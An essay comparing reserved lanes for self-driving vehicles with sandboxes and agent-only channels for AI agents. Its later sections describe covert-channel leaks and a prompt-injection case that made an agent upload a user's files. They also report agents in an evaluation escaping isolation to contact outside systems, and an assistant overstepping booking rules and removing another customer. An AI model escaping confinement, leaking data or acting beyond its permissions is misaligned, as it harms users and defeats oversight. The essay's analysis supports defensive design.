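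Supporters hoped that computers could drive cars faster and closer together, so that a motorway could carry more traffic in a city with no room to build another. They also hoped that computers would make fewer mistakes than human drivers. Some safety experts expected little safety benefit, because a relatively small share of the most serious crashes happen on urban motorways.

The demonstration took place in August 1997 on 7.6 miles (12 km) of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego. According to Wastewater Digest's *Nation's first automated highway system demonstrated in San Diego* (2000), the plan called for a magnet in the pavement every metre, or about 12,000 per lane. Cars followed the magnets or a radar-reflective strip, or steered using a camera, and some drove in closely spaced groups called platoons. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* reports that automated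 cars also mixed with manually driven ones. The organizers meant to display the technology rather than assess it, although they drove thousands of automated miles in preparation.

That December the department said it would stop funding the consortium. It wanted safety technology that carmakers could introduce sooner, such as collision warnings, and the law that paid for the research had just expired. The reviewers agreed. Menzies gives their reasons in *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*: seven years was too short, the consortium had to both promote automated highways and judge them objectively, and its need for consensus made it slow to change course.

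The consortium's early results suggested that automated vehicles would need their own lanes for safety and to carry more traffic. Many state and local officials doubted that they could pay for such lanes or defend them politically.

### Fewer surprises and shorter gaps

Supporters still make much the same case. In *Automated Vehicles and Infrastructure Enablers*, a 2025 report for the engineering society SAE, Coyner and Bittner point out that a reserved lane is a simpler environment than a road shared with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. In Floridi's terms, the lane is an envelope for the car.

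Vehicles in the lane could also coordinate. In Duong's *Fasten your seatbelts*, Shantanu Chakraborty of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) gives the example of a queue at a traffic light. Each driver waits for the car ahead to move and then takes a moment to react, so the delays add up along the queue. Automated vehicles could all set off together.

Coordination would allow shorter gaps on a motorway too. The number of vehicles that pass a point in one lane each hour is:

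$$q = \frac{3600}{h + L/v}$$

Here $h$ is the gap between vehicles in seconds, $L$ is the length of a vehicle and $v$ is its speed. For 5 m cars at 100 km/h, a gap of 1.5 seconds gives about 2,140 cars an hour. A gap of 0.6 seconds gives about 4,620, more than twice as many.

In mixed traffic, few cars could use the shorter gap, because an automated car needs another one directly in front of it to coordinate with. If 10% of cars are automated and they are spread at random, only one automated car in ten is in that position, compared with all of them in a reserved lane.

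However, short gaps between cars reduce the safety that the lane provides. At 100 km/h, a 0.6-second gap is 17 m, compared with 42 m for 1.5 seconds. If the radio link fails just as the car in front brakes hard, the car behind has less than half as much room.

### Paint, barriers and whole roads

The cheapest reserved lane is a painted one. Sha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety impact of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles*, cite a European definition that calls a reserved lane "dedicated" if it has no barrier and "segregated" if it has one. A painted lane relies on rules about who may enter, the weakest means of separation. Chakraborty suggests fining drivers who misuse it, as with bus lanes, but admits that "we can only trust that drivers obey the signs and road rules".

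Painted lines also don't stop a faulty automated car from leaving its lane. In *Safety Impact Evaluation of a Narrow Automated Vehicle-Exclusive Reversible Lane*, Ghanipoor Machiani, Jahangiri and colleagues (2021) found 186 complaints to the US road safety regulator about cars' steering and lane-keeping, 37% of which described a car swerving into another lane. A concrete barrier would protect drivers in neighbouring lanes, but the car would hit the barrier instead, and in a single lane with barriers on both sides it would block everyone behind it.

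Japan's proposed Autoflow Road would go further than a reserved lane. It would carry freight on unmanned vehicles along its own route, removing passengers as well as other drivers. This is the closest road equivalent of a fenced robot cell. By the end of July 2025, 104 private companies had joined a consortium to explore the idea, according to Japan's transport ministry (MLIT, 2025).

MLIT's *令和７年度実証実験の結果について*, on the results of the first trials, reports that the concept worked under limited conditions. Some of the tests involved a single vehicle on a straight route with no merging. The ministry still has to test several vehicles together, as well as gradients and radio conditions like those of a real motorway. It also has to work out how to maintain and repair a road designed to have nobody on it, work that has injured many people in robot cells.

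### Joining and leaving the lane

Self-driving vehicles rarely start and finish their journeys in a reserved lane, so they usually have to mix with other traffic to enter and leave it. On an American motorway with three lanes in each direction, a reserved left lane is on the far side from most ramps. A car has to change lanes twice among human drivers to reach it and twice more to get back to an exit.

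In Michigan's plan for Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit, vehicles would enter and leave the reserved lane at access points at least 2,000 feet (610 m) long, according to the Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor*. A car at 105 km/h takes about 21 seconds to cover that distance, and other vehicles may be moving into and out of the lane during that time. Fewer access points would reduce this mixing but make the lane less useful. Flexible posts along the state's 3-mile pilot lane already keep drivers in it from reaching a rest area and the Belleville Road exit, according to the department's *CAV corridor pilot update* (2023).

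Japan, where people drive on the left, put its lane for automated trucks on the left, next to the ramps. *自動運転車用レーンの設定区間*, from the motorway operator NEXCO, favours this position because a truck in trouble can stop on the shoulder. The trucks also don't have to cross other lanes, but every other vehicle that joins or leaves the motorway has to cross theirs.

Merging is harder for a truck than for a car because a truck needs a longer gap and accelerates more slowly, so it is less able to adjust its timing at the last moment. In the Japanese trial, roadside sensors measured the speed and position of approaching traffic that the truck's own sensors could not yet detect, and the truck used these measurements to time its acceleration.

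MLIT's *自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について* (2026) reports that following vehicles changed lanes to avoid the truck in four of the 48 merges made without this help (8.3%), and in none of the 20 merges where the truck used the information to time its acceleration. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the true rate were still 8.3%, there would be about an 18% chance of seeing no avoidance in 20 merges.

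### What the simulations found

Most of the evidence on the safety of these lanes comes from simulations, because little real traffic has used them. UNSW's announcement of Chakraborty's study says, without giving figures, that reserved lanes significantly improved safety and traffic flow in a modelled network that also included pedestrians and cyclists.

Sha and colleagues, at Loughborough University, Imperial College London and the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, modelled part of Greater Manchester, including the M602 motorway and the A6, a major non-motorway road. All the automated cars in the model can drive themselves everywhere, and a second generation drives better than the first. Vans and lorries become automated at least as fast as cars. The researchers ran each scenario ten times.

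The table gives their estimates of crashes per kilometre driven, with entirely human-driven traffic set at 100.

| Automated share of cars | No reserved lane | Lane on motorway | Lanes on motorway and A6 | Innermost lane of A6 | Outermost lane of A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92 | 98 | 102 | 91 | 97 |
| 40% | 87 | 97 | 89 | 77 | 83 |
| 60% | 73 | 77 | 74 | 64 | 72 |
| 80% | 52 | 66 | 60 | 53 | 55 |

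Raising the share of automated cars reduced crashes in nearly every case, but at every share tested, reserving a motorway lane for them led to more crashes than letting them mix with other traffic. Sha and colleagues attribute the extra crashes to heavy traffic in the separate lanes. Reserved lanes had their best results on the A6 when 40% or 60% of cars were automated.

The simulation counts conflicts, not observed crashes. A conflict is a moment when two vehicles would collide within a set time if neither changed speed or direction. The limit was 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 1.0 or 0.5 seconds for automated cars, depending on their generation. A human driver 1.2 seconds from a collision therefore counted as a conflict, but a first-generation automated car did not. Automated cars' faster reactions may justify the shorter limits, but part of the safety benefit comes from this difference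 in counting.

Sha and colleagues had no suitable crash data for automated vehicles, so they used a statistical method to estimate crashes from conflicts. With 80% of cars automated, conflicts fell by 53–58%, but estimated crashes fell by only 34–48%. The researchers warn that studies that measure only conflicts may overstate the benefits.

The University of Granada study *Evaluating the safety impact of employing a dedicated lane* (Miqdady, de Oña and de Oña, 2023) modelled about 20 km of motorway and used traffic conflicts to assess safety. Automated vehicles had to use the reserved lane when they made up 30% of traffic or less, and could choose whether to use it when their share was higher. The lane always improved safety in congestion. In light traffic, it was best to introduce the lane only once highly automated vehicles exceeded 55% of traffic.

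The congestion result is hard to reconcile with the Manchester model, in which a reserved motorway lane did harm. The two models differ in their roads, traffic and rules for using the lane, and at least one may misrepresent how people drive beside such a lane.

Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues considered a reversible lane on Interstate 15 in San Diego, the site of the 1997 demonstration. The lane would be only 9 feet (2.7 m) wide instead of the usual 12 (3.7 m), since automated cars may hold their position more accurately than human drivers do. The simulation covered about 7 miles in the morning rush hour, with 15%, 30% or 45% of cars automated. These cars drove themselves but could signal a human to take over.

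Mixing automated cars into ordinary traffic made no measurable difference to flow, but giving them the narrow lane increased it by up to 14%, depending on the place and the share of automated cars. The model did not count conflicts, so its evidence on safety is indirect. Average speeds fell by 2–8 mph, mainly because the researchers assumed that automated cars in their own lane would obey the speed limit. Lower speeds may make crashes less severe. However, most other drivers exceeded the limit, so the difference in speed between the reserved lane and its neighbour grew to as much as 14 mph (23 km/h). A human driver who pulled into the reserved lane could come up quickly behind a slower car.

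### The penetration problem

Suppose a motorway has four equally busy lanes and 10% of its vehicles are automated. If one lane is reserved for those vehicles, the other 90% must fit into three. Each ordinary lane then carries 30% of the traffic instead of 25%, a rise of 20%, while the reserved lane's share falls from 25% to 10%.

For $n$ lanes and an automated share of $p$, the load on each ordinary lane changes by a factor of:

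$$\frac{n(1-p)}{n-1}$$

If 10% of the traffic on a three-lane motorway is automated, reserving one lane for it would raise the load on each ordinary lane by 35%. On a four-lane motorway already at 85% of its capacity, the ordinary lanes would reach 102% and traffic would jam. Reserving a lane avoids adding to the load on the ordinary lanes only when the automated share reaches $1/n$, where $n$ is the total number of lanes, or 25% with four lanes.

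When a larger share of vehicles is automated, the reserved lane can become overcrowded. At 55%, the single lane would have to carry 2.2 times its original load, which might not be possible even with very short gaps between vehicles. If it couldn't, some automated vehicles would have to use the ordinary lanes, as the Granada model allowed above 30%, and would again be in mixed traffic.

Reserved lanes may be useful at some intermediate share of self-driving vehicles, but researchers disagree about what that share is. Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues surveyed 17 experts, most of whom thought a share of 10–30% would be enough to make a lane viable and that authorities might want to close it above 50%. For light traffic, the Granada study suggests introducing the lane at about that same 50%. Coyner and Bittner report that simulations and economic analysis do not support widespread reserved lanes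 until the share is much higher than in 2025.

Guhathakurta and Kumar (2019), in *When and Where are Dedicated Lanes Needed under Mixed Traffic*, reached a very different conclusion about travel times. They varied the share of self-driving vehicles from 1% to 40% on a small invented network and found the largest time savings at 1%, where their model reserved 14 of the 21 road links for those vehicles. This result is hard to believe. The chosen links also change erratically from one percentage to the next, so the search may not have found the best arrangement. The study did not examine safety.

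NCHRP's *Dedicating Lanes for Priority or Exclusive Use by Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a study published by the US National Academies, describes reserved lanes as a possible incentive for people to buy such vehicles. Its model assumed cars that steer and control their speed within a lane but leave other decisions, such as when to change lanes, to a human driver. The incentive would favour people who can afford a new car at the expense of everyone in the other, more crowded lanes, and some of the experts in the Interstate 15 survey objected to this. American carpool lanes had a similar problem. Evaluations found them underused, and Sha and colleagues note that this led to lanes that people driving alone can pay to use.

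### Michigan and Japan

The lanes that Michigan and Japan have tried avoid the problem of having too few self-driving vehicles to fill them mainly by letting other vehicles in. Michigan's pilot opened in spring 2024 on the left lane of westbound Interstate 94, with sensors and radio equipment on poles beside it. Cavnue, the private developer, paid for the design and construction. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the lane would be open to everyone except semi-trucks, and that its equipment would communicate with cars that have adaptive cruise control and lane assistance. Signs would close the lane to ordinary drivers only during off-peak tests.

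The Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project* gives December 2025 as the pilot's expected end but lists no safety results. The full lane would be 39 miles long, and its environmental review finished in April 2025, according to the Permitting Dashboard, a US government website. The lane would also open to all cars at first, and the state might restrict it later. Cavnue expected half of cars to have some automation by the early 2030s, according to Axios' *First look* (2024). That includes cars whose drivers still have to watch the road, so a lane restricted to automated vehicles could still be full of human drivers.

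Japan began its priority-lane trial on 3 March 2025 on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between the Suruga Bay Numazu and Hamamatsu service areas. METI's *自動運転車優先レーンを設定します* (2024), a notice from the economy ministry, sets the hours as 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays, outside holiday periods. Automated test trucks have priority in the left lane, but other vehicles may use it and are only asked not to obstruct them. This stretch has plenty of capacity and, as NEXCO points out, fewer junctions than the parallel Tomei Expressway.

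MLIT found no marked change in traffic between October 2024, before the lane existed, and October 2025, partly because there were so few automated trucks. In 2025, 45–54% of heavy vehicles used the left lane, depending on the hour. At most hours, this share was slightly higher than the year before, even though the usual rule assigning heavy trucks to a lane was suspended. One slow vehicle stayed in front of an automated truck for more than a minute without giving way.

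Test trucks left a service area, merged, drove the section, exited and parked without anyone's hands on the wheel. MLIT found no major problem with the driving system, but people on board sometimes had to take over, for example when a vehicle was parked in the acceleration lane. Logistics Manager's *Autonomous trucking trial completed in Japan* describes another trial, in which a truck carried freight about 500 km between Tokyo and Osaka and used automated driving for around 100 km.

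The ministry planned a harder trial for 2026 on about 40 km of the Tohoku Expressway, where trucks have roughly 200 m to merge instead of 500 m. Roadside help will matter more there, but it can fail. In a separate trial of automated buses in Shijonawate, a programming error made a roadside sensor wrongly report that a junction was clear. Staff on board had to intervene several times, and the repair took about 19 days.

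### Driverless taxis in ordinary traffic

The safety case for reserved lanes assumes that automated vehicles and human drivers are dangerous to each other. The American company Waymo has tested this assumption on a large scale by running driverless taxis in ordinary city traffic.

In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities. They used crash reports that US regulators require from Waymo, covering 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million km) up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) collisions with other vehicles at intersections that caused an injury. By September 2025 the company had reached 127 million miles and reported similar reductions.

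A fair objection to the study is that Waymo's employees wrote it and the company supplied the mileage. The human rate for injury crashes is also adjusted upward by an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police, and human averages include drunk drivers and old cars. A separate study, which Waymo also co-wrote, with the reinsurer Swiss Re, avoided some of these problems by using insurance claims and comparing Waymo with newer cars as well as with the average. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

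Neither study can show much about deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles with human drivers. Averages can also hide particular faults. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis drove past stopped school buses. And one company's good record doesn't show that another's cars are safe. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 6 m after another car knocked her into the taxi's path.

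Even so, reductions this large are hard to explain away, and they weaken the claim that such cars need separation. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes a year on some road. If automated cars replace 10% of them and crash at a fifth of the human rate, the total falls to 92, with automated cars causing two. A perfect reserved lane could prevent those two. But if crowding in the other lanes raised the remaining 90 by 3%, that would add 2.7 crashes, and the lane would do more harm than good.

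Trucks on motorways need separate consideration, because nearly all the miles in the Waymo comparison were on slower city streets. A 25-tonne truck at 80 km/h has 50 times the kinetic energy of a 2-tonne taxi at 40 km/h, and an automated truck from a new company has no comparable safety record. Giving such trucks their own lane at night, when the road has spare room, would inconvenience other drivers only slightly, though the trucks would still have to merge with other traffic at both ends.

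## Isolated computing environments for AI agents

Unlike a truck, an AI agent acts through software, so it can harm people anywhere its commands reach, for example by deleting a hospital's records or emailing a confidential file to a stranger. The closest counterpart to a robot cell is a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, networks and services a program can access. The limits usually also cover credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let an agent act in someone's name.

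Like a fence, a sandbox lowers the exposure $p$ rather than the failure rate $f$. Exposure here means that the agent can reach something people depend on, such as their money or data. An agent in a sandbox may still delete every file it can find, but if those files are temporary copies, the owner loses only a little work.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop's program charges some customers twice. A programmer describes the fault on GitHub, a site where many companies keep their code, and assigns it to GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys afterwards. It can access the code for this program but not the company's other projects, and it can access passwords and keys only if someone has added them specifically for it.

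The agent responds only to people who already have permission to change the code. GitHub also filters out hidden characters in their comments, which could carry instructions the programmer can't see. This is one defence against prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI agent will read it and the agent wrongly follows it as an instruction.

Inside the environment, the agent can edit the code and run tests. A firewall blocks connections to addresses outside an approved list. When it blocks one, GitHub shows a warning with the address and the command that made the request.

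The agent can't directly change the main version of the program. It saves the repair on a branch, a separate version that people can inspect first. GitHub scans the new code for security flaws, stray passwords and outside components with known vulnerabilities. Since June 2026 these checks have also covered code from other companies' agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). A person then reviews the change. Whoever requested it can't approve it, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

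The most difficult crossing point is the exit from the sandbox, because the repaired program will then run on the shop's servers and charge real customers. A car door that leaves a robot cell, by comparison, does nothing by itself. The sandbox protects the shop only while the agent is working. After that, the shop depends on the scans and the reviewer to catch any flaw in the repair.

### Robbins's conditions for opaque AI

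Nobody can fully explain why a modern AI model produces a particular output. Robbins, who turned Floridi's envelope into a condition for accepting AI, argued in 2019 that people can still accept using such a model if they know its training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries.

One of Robbins's examples is a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or not. It may work well because it doesn't use reasons that a dermatologist could put into words, so demanding such reasons could make it worse. Doctors still need to know about its training data, because a program trained mostly on fair skin does badly on darker skin.

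Robbins contrasts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with a driverless car. AlphaGo can only output legal Go moves, so its output would be harmless even if someone fed it live security-camera footage from around the world. A driverless car also receives inputs that nobody can list in advance, but its outputs include steering and acceleration, which can kill people.

Robbins gives no formula, but the condition for a machine with unpredictable inputs amounts to:

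$$f(x) \in H \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the machine's output for input $x$, and $H$ is the set of harmless outputs. The condition restricts the machine's outputs but not how it works inside. The rules of Go guarantee that AlphaGo meets this condition, whatever the program has learned.

Driverless cars fail this test, and Robbins concluded that using them would be unethical if enclosing their roads proved too difficult. Waymo's low injury rates count against that conclusion. Robbins accepted that an unenclosed machine might do less harm than people, giving the example of a hypothetical robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first. But Robbins thought this would be "next to impossible" to prove, especially before the robot was in use. Waymo did have to put its taxis on public roads to get its evidence.

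### Agents with open-ended tasks

Robbins accepted that these conditions would exclude general-purpose AI, which would do many kinds of task, accept unlimited inputs and produce varied outputs. That seemed a small loss in 2019 because such AI was "not even on the horizon", and Robbins saw little point in discussing its ethics.

Seven years later, millions of people use AI that fits this description fairly well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, lists "underspecified objectives" among the things that distinguish agents from earlier systems. The same agent might repair a program and then compare insurance contracts. Robbins was wrong to treat the problem as remote, whether or not such agents count as general AI.

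People can't know most of what Robbins wanted them to know about these agents. The inputs can be almost any text, the function is whatever the user asks for, and developers seldom publish all of their training data. People can still know the boundaries and, through them, the outputs. A sandbox can limit both even if no one understands the model inside it.

GitHub's coding agent is therefore closer to AlphaGo than its abilities suggest, because its main output is a proposal that has no effect until someone accepts it. The same model with access to email and a bank account is more like a driverless car. Robbins discusses a similar difficulty with driverless cars, which contain many algorithms, and recommends judging the whole machine people encounter as well as its parts. Nelson Shea's definition of a robot application likewise includes the tool the arm is holding.

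Robbins also imagines a Go program whose function is "not letting an opposing player win", and which messes up the board when it is about to lose. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a similar real case. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes reserved them further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. If the booking system had offered the assistant only legal moves, such as taking a free place or cancelling its own user's booking, the other customer would have kept their place.

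Each restriction of this kind also makes an agent less useful. An agent that can't reach the internet can't look up the manual for a component it is repairing, and one that can't send email can't ask a supplier for a refund. People pay for agents largely because nobody has to list the permitted actions in advance.

### The confinement problem

Even a program with very limited access may leak information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, such as a company using a rented payroll program. The program needs the employees' salaries to do its job, and the confinement problem is how to stop it from passing them to its owner.

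Lampson divided the ways a program could leak data into three groups. The program might store data where its owner can later read it. It might use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, where the amount charged could carry a little information. The third group consists of covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses a shared computer, and other programs can observe the resulting changes in speed.

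Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical" because ordinary programs constantly need services from the operating system. He instead proposed trusting a few programs, such as the operating system, and confining everything else that the confined program uses. The confined program must also keep no information from one use to the next.

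GitHub follows the rule about memory by destroying the agent's environment after each task. But it says its firewall does not cover connected tool servers, which give an agent access to outside data and services, or the steps that set up the environment. An organization that uses these has to trust them or confine them some other way.

Closing covert channels may require deliberately slowing a program down. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that this seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson had suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, limiting how much information a channel can carry.

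Limiting how fast data can leak protects large secrets better than small ones. At a hypothetical rate of one bit per second, a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit digital key would take just over four minutes. A slow channel may therefore be acceptable in a sandbox that holds a large database, but digital keys should be kept outside it.

Leaks are also hard to notice. Lampson pointed out that a program that leaks data usually leaves no sign of it, whereas one that does its job badly produces wrong results. Isolated computing environments therefore partly lose one of the main advantages of a physical boundary, which is that a log on the gate soon shows whether people are going through it.

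### How current products isolate agents

The six agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, separating high-risk agents from other systems, and preventing agents from altering the logs of their own actions. They also recommend that organizations start with little access and extend it gradually. Even with these precautions, they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

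Commercial products are less restrictive, and they isolate agents in different ways. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three arrangements:

| Product | Where the agent runs code | What that code can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary environment on Anthropic's servers | None of the files on the user's computer | No lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | Sandbox on the user's computer | Can read files, but changes them only in the workspace; no network by default | Users must judge requests for more access |
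| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own | Folders the user has selected | A company's security software can't see inside |

Claude Code is for programmers, who can often tell what a command will do, but Cowork is for office workers, who often can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a firmer boundary that doesn't rely on the user's judgement. Cowork also keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine, so code running inside can't leak them.

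An approved list of network addresses can permit more than its designers intended. Anthropic learned from an outside report that hidden instructions in a file could make its Cowork agent send the user's other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the transfer, because the service had to be on the approved list for Cowork to work. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants the agent every capability available there, and it now blocks requests made with credentials other than the user's.

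In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation communicated with one another and reached outside systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found this in an investigation for the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Because isolation can fail in this way, operators can't rely on a sandbox's design alone and have to check what their agents actually reach.

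### Why users widen access

People tend to get around a sandbox when it slows them down, as they do with guards on factory machines. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. If the shop's repair needs a new component from the internet, the quickest solution may be to open the network and leave it open.

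GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that administrators can add addresses, such as an internal store of software components, to the approved list for a whole organization, or turn the firewall off for all of it. Adding addresses is often necessary, but turning the firewall off removes a safeguard from every project to solve what may be a problem in one.

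The six agencies illustrate the danger with an imagined agent that approves purchases. To "reduce friction", the organization gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker who takes over one minor tool the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

Another option is to keep the boundary and ask the user before each exception. This works only if users read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. A high rate is to be expected, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

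Anthropic tested how well people review an AI agent's requests by having 1,053 paid testers do a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

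The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. But the decline over a session is to be expected when people get tired of clicking, and it would probably happen in real work too.

Auto mode is an alternative to segregation because it judges each action instead of limiting what the agent can reach. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. A sandbox without network access stops an upload even if the user and the classifier have both approved it. Sandboxing also reduces the number of decisions users have to make. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%.

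As agents become more capable, confining them means giving up more useful work, so the pressure to give them more access grows. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. It now grants that level of access routinely and says its developers are more productive as a result.

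## Channels and networks for agents only

An agent that repairs code can work in a sandbox, but an agent that books flights has to use the same airline booking system as human customers. For such services, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent channels, which are interfaces or network routes reserved for AI agents. A channel would let the agent reach the airline while keeping its traffic apart from other traffic.

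### The agent-channel proposal

An airline can build a channel for agents by giving them their own software interface, so that an agent sends a short structured request instead of clicking through web pages. Agents can also have their own network infrastructure, such as a reserved block of internet addresses or a separate routing system. The airline can build an interface by itself, but reserved addresses would probably need an agreement among many organizations.

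Separating traffic is a familiar precaution. Chan and colleagues point out that payment companies isolate the systems that handle cardholders' data, and that some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks to protect patients' privacy if an intruder gets into one. A hospital owns its networks and knows which computers belong on them, but an airline can't tell who or what is sending it a request.

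The third precedent, guest Wi-Fi, is a closer match because it is designed for unfamiliar devices. A router puts such a device on the restricted guest network unless the device's owner knows the main password. An airline that copied this would treat every visitor as an agent until the visitor proved otherwise.

A channel would let the airline monitor agents and set rules for them alone, such as letting them undo any booking within an hour. If a harmful message started spreading from agent to agent, the airline could shut the channel while people kept booking. The channel would also give attackers fewer places to hide instructions. A web page can contain changes that affect an agent but that people don't notice, and a structured interface leaves most of these out. Some danger would remain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because agents still have to read text, such as a hotel's description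 of its rooms.

All of this depends on agents using the channel. The proposed incentive is a higher rate limit, which caps the number of requests a visitor may send in a given time. Suppose the website allows 10 fare searches a minute and the channel allows 1,000. An agent comparing 5,000 fares would need more than eight hours on the website but only five minutes in the channel, while an agent booking one seat on one flight would gain almost nothing from the higher limit.

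Chan and colleagues recognize that agent channels would be less effective if they were not widely used. Monitoring a channel would miss incidents elsewhere, and shutting it down would not stop agents outside it. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate agents from ordinary software, because agents write software. An agent might write a small program that checks fares every night, and the program's requests would look like those of any other fare checker. Chan and colleagues are less worried about people or ordinary programs using an agent channel, since its rules would apply to them too.

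### Interfaces, identities and payments in 2026

By late 2026, agents have several interfaces of their own. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects them to outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, now at the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies find one another and share tasks. Each agent has an "Agent Card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it.

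Payment protocols followed in autumn 2025. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, users digitally sign a mandate that sets out what an agent may buy. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a protocol for purchases made through ChatGPT. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests so that shops can tell the agents from unwanted bots.

How to identify agents is less settled. The US standards institute NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its priorities are agents' identity, authorization and security, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026).

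None of these protocols stops agents from using websites built for people. OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in 2025, shopped through an ordinary web browser. OpenClaw, open-source software for running an agent on one's own computer, also has a browser tool. When Shapira and colleagues asked OpenClaw agents to open accounts with an ordinary email provider, they needed a lot of human help. But agents occasionally managed long tasks alone, including setting up an email service over several hours.

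In 2025 Chan and colleagues thought that separate channels might be attractive because agents had trouble with websites built for people, but warned that this advantage might not last. That advantage has already shrunk as agents have improved. A service that wants agents to use a separate channel will increasingly have to make it better for them than the human one, or keep them out of the human one.

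### Telling agents from people

Keeping people out of an agents-only channel requires a gate that can distinguish them from agents. Sensors in a car factory can distinguish a person from a car body by size and shape, but online, people and agents both appear as a series of requests.

The traditional test is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as distorted letters that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs as unreliable. Another possible test is whether a visitor clicks faster than a person could. If so, the site can monitor the visitor more closely or offer fewer functions, which in effect creates a separate channel for agents without new infrastructure. But an agent can avoid detection by pausing between clicks.

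Even a fairly accurate test for telling agents from people would misdirect many people. As an invented example, suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 100,000 of them from agents. If its test catches 95% of the agents but also flags 2% of the people, it would send 95,000 agents and 18,000 people to the agent channel and let 5,000 agents through as people. A stricter test would catch more agents but also annoy more customers by sending them to the wrong channel.

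A service can instead ask agents to identify themselves. Chan and colleagues propose a unique identifier for each running copy of an agent, which has its own user, memory and tools. The identifier could link to certificates, for example about how much the agent may do without approval, and to the person or company responsible for the agent. If an agent divided a job among several others, the identifiers could connect their actions to the original agent.

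The researchers compare this link to a car's licence plate, which leads to a registered owner. A plate is useful after a crash, but people can still drive without one. An identifier can likewise show that a visitor is an agent, but a visitor without one may still be an agent. Thieves could also steal identifiers or use leaked records of an agent's activity to choose valuable targets.

Certificates may be unreliable if nobody checks them properly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It often made no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

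The opposite approach is proof of personhood, a credential that shows its holder is human. An issuer could check someone's passport once and give them a digital credential that websites could verify without learning their name. This protects privacy better than showing every site a passport, though people without identity documents might not be able to get the credential.

Such a credential proves that a person holds it, but not that the person is typing. Many people would lend theirs to an agent, since they use agents to avoid doing things themselves. Its main use is therefore to limit how many people one user can pretend to be. If everyone can get only one, somebody who runs 88 agents can't pass them off as 88 people. Chan and colleagues mention a related credential for agents, which would reveal only that some real person is responsible for the agent. They warn that weaker anonymity could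 discourage whistleblowers, so they don't recommend tying every agent to an identity.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026, is a large public test of an agent-only network. AI agents post, comment and vote on the forum, which is modelled on Reddit, while people are supposed only to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, which prompts them to check the site at regular intervals. Moltbook has to let agents in and keep people out, which is the reverse of the airline's problem.

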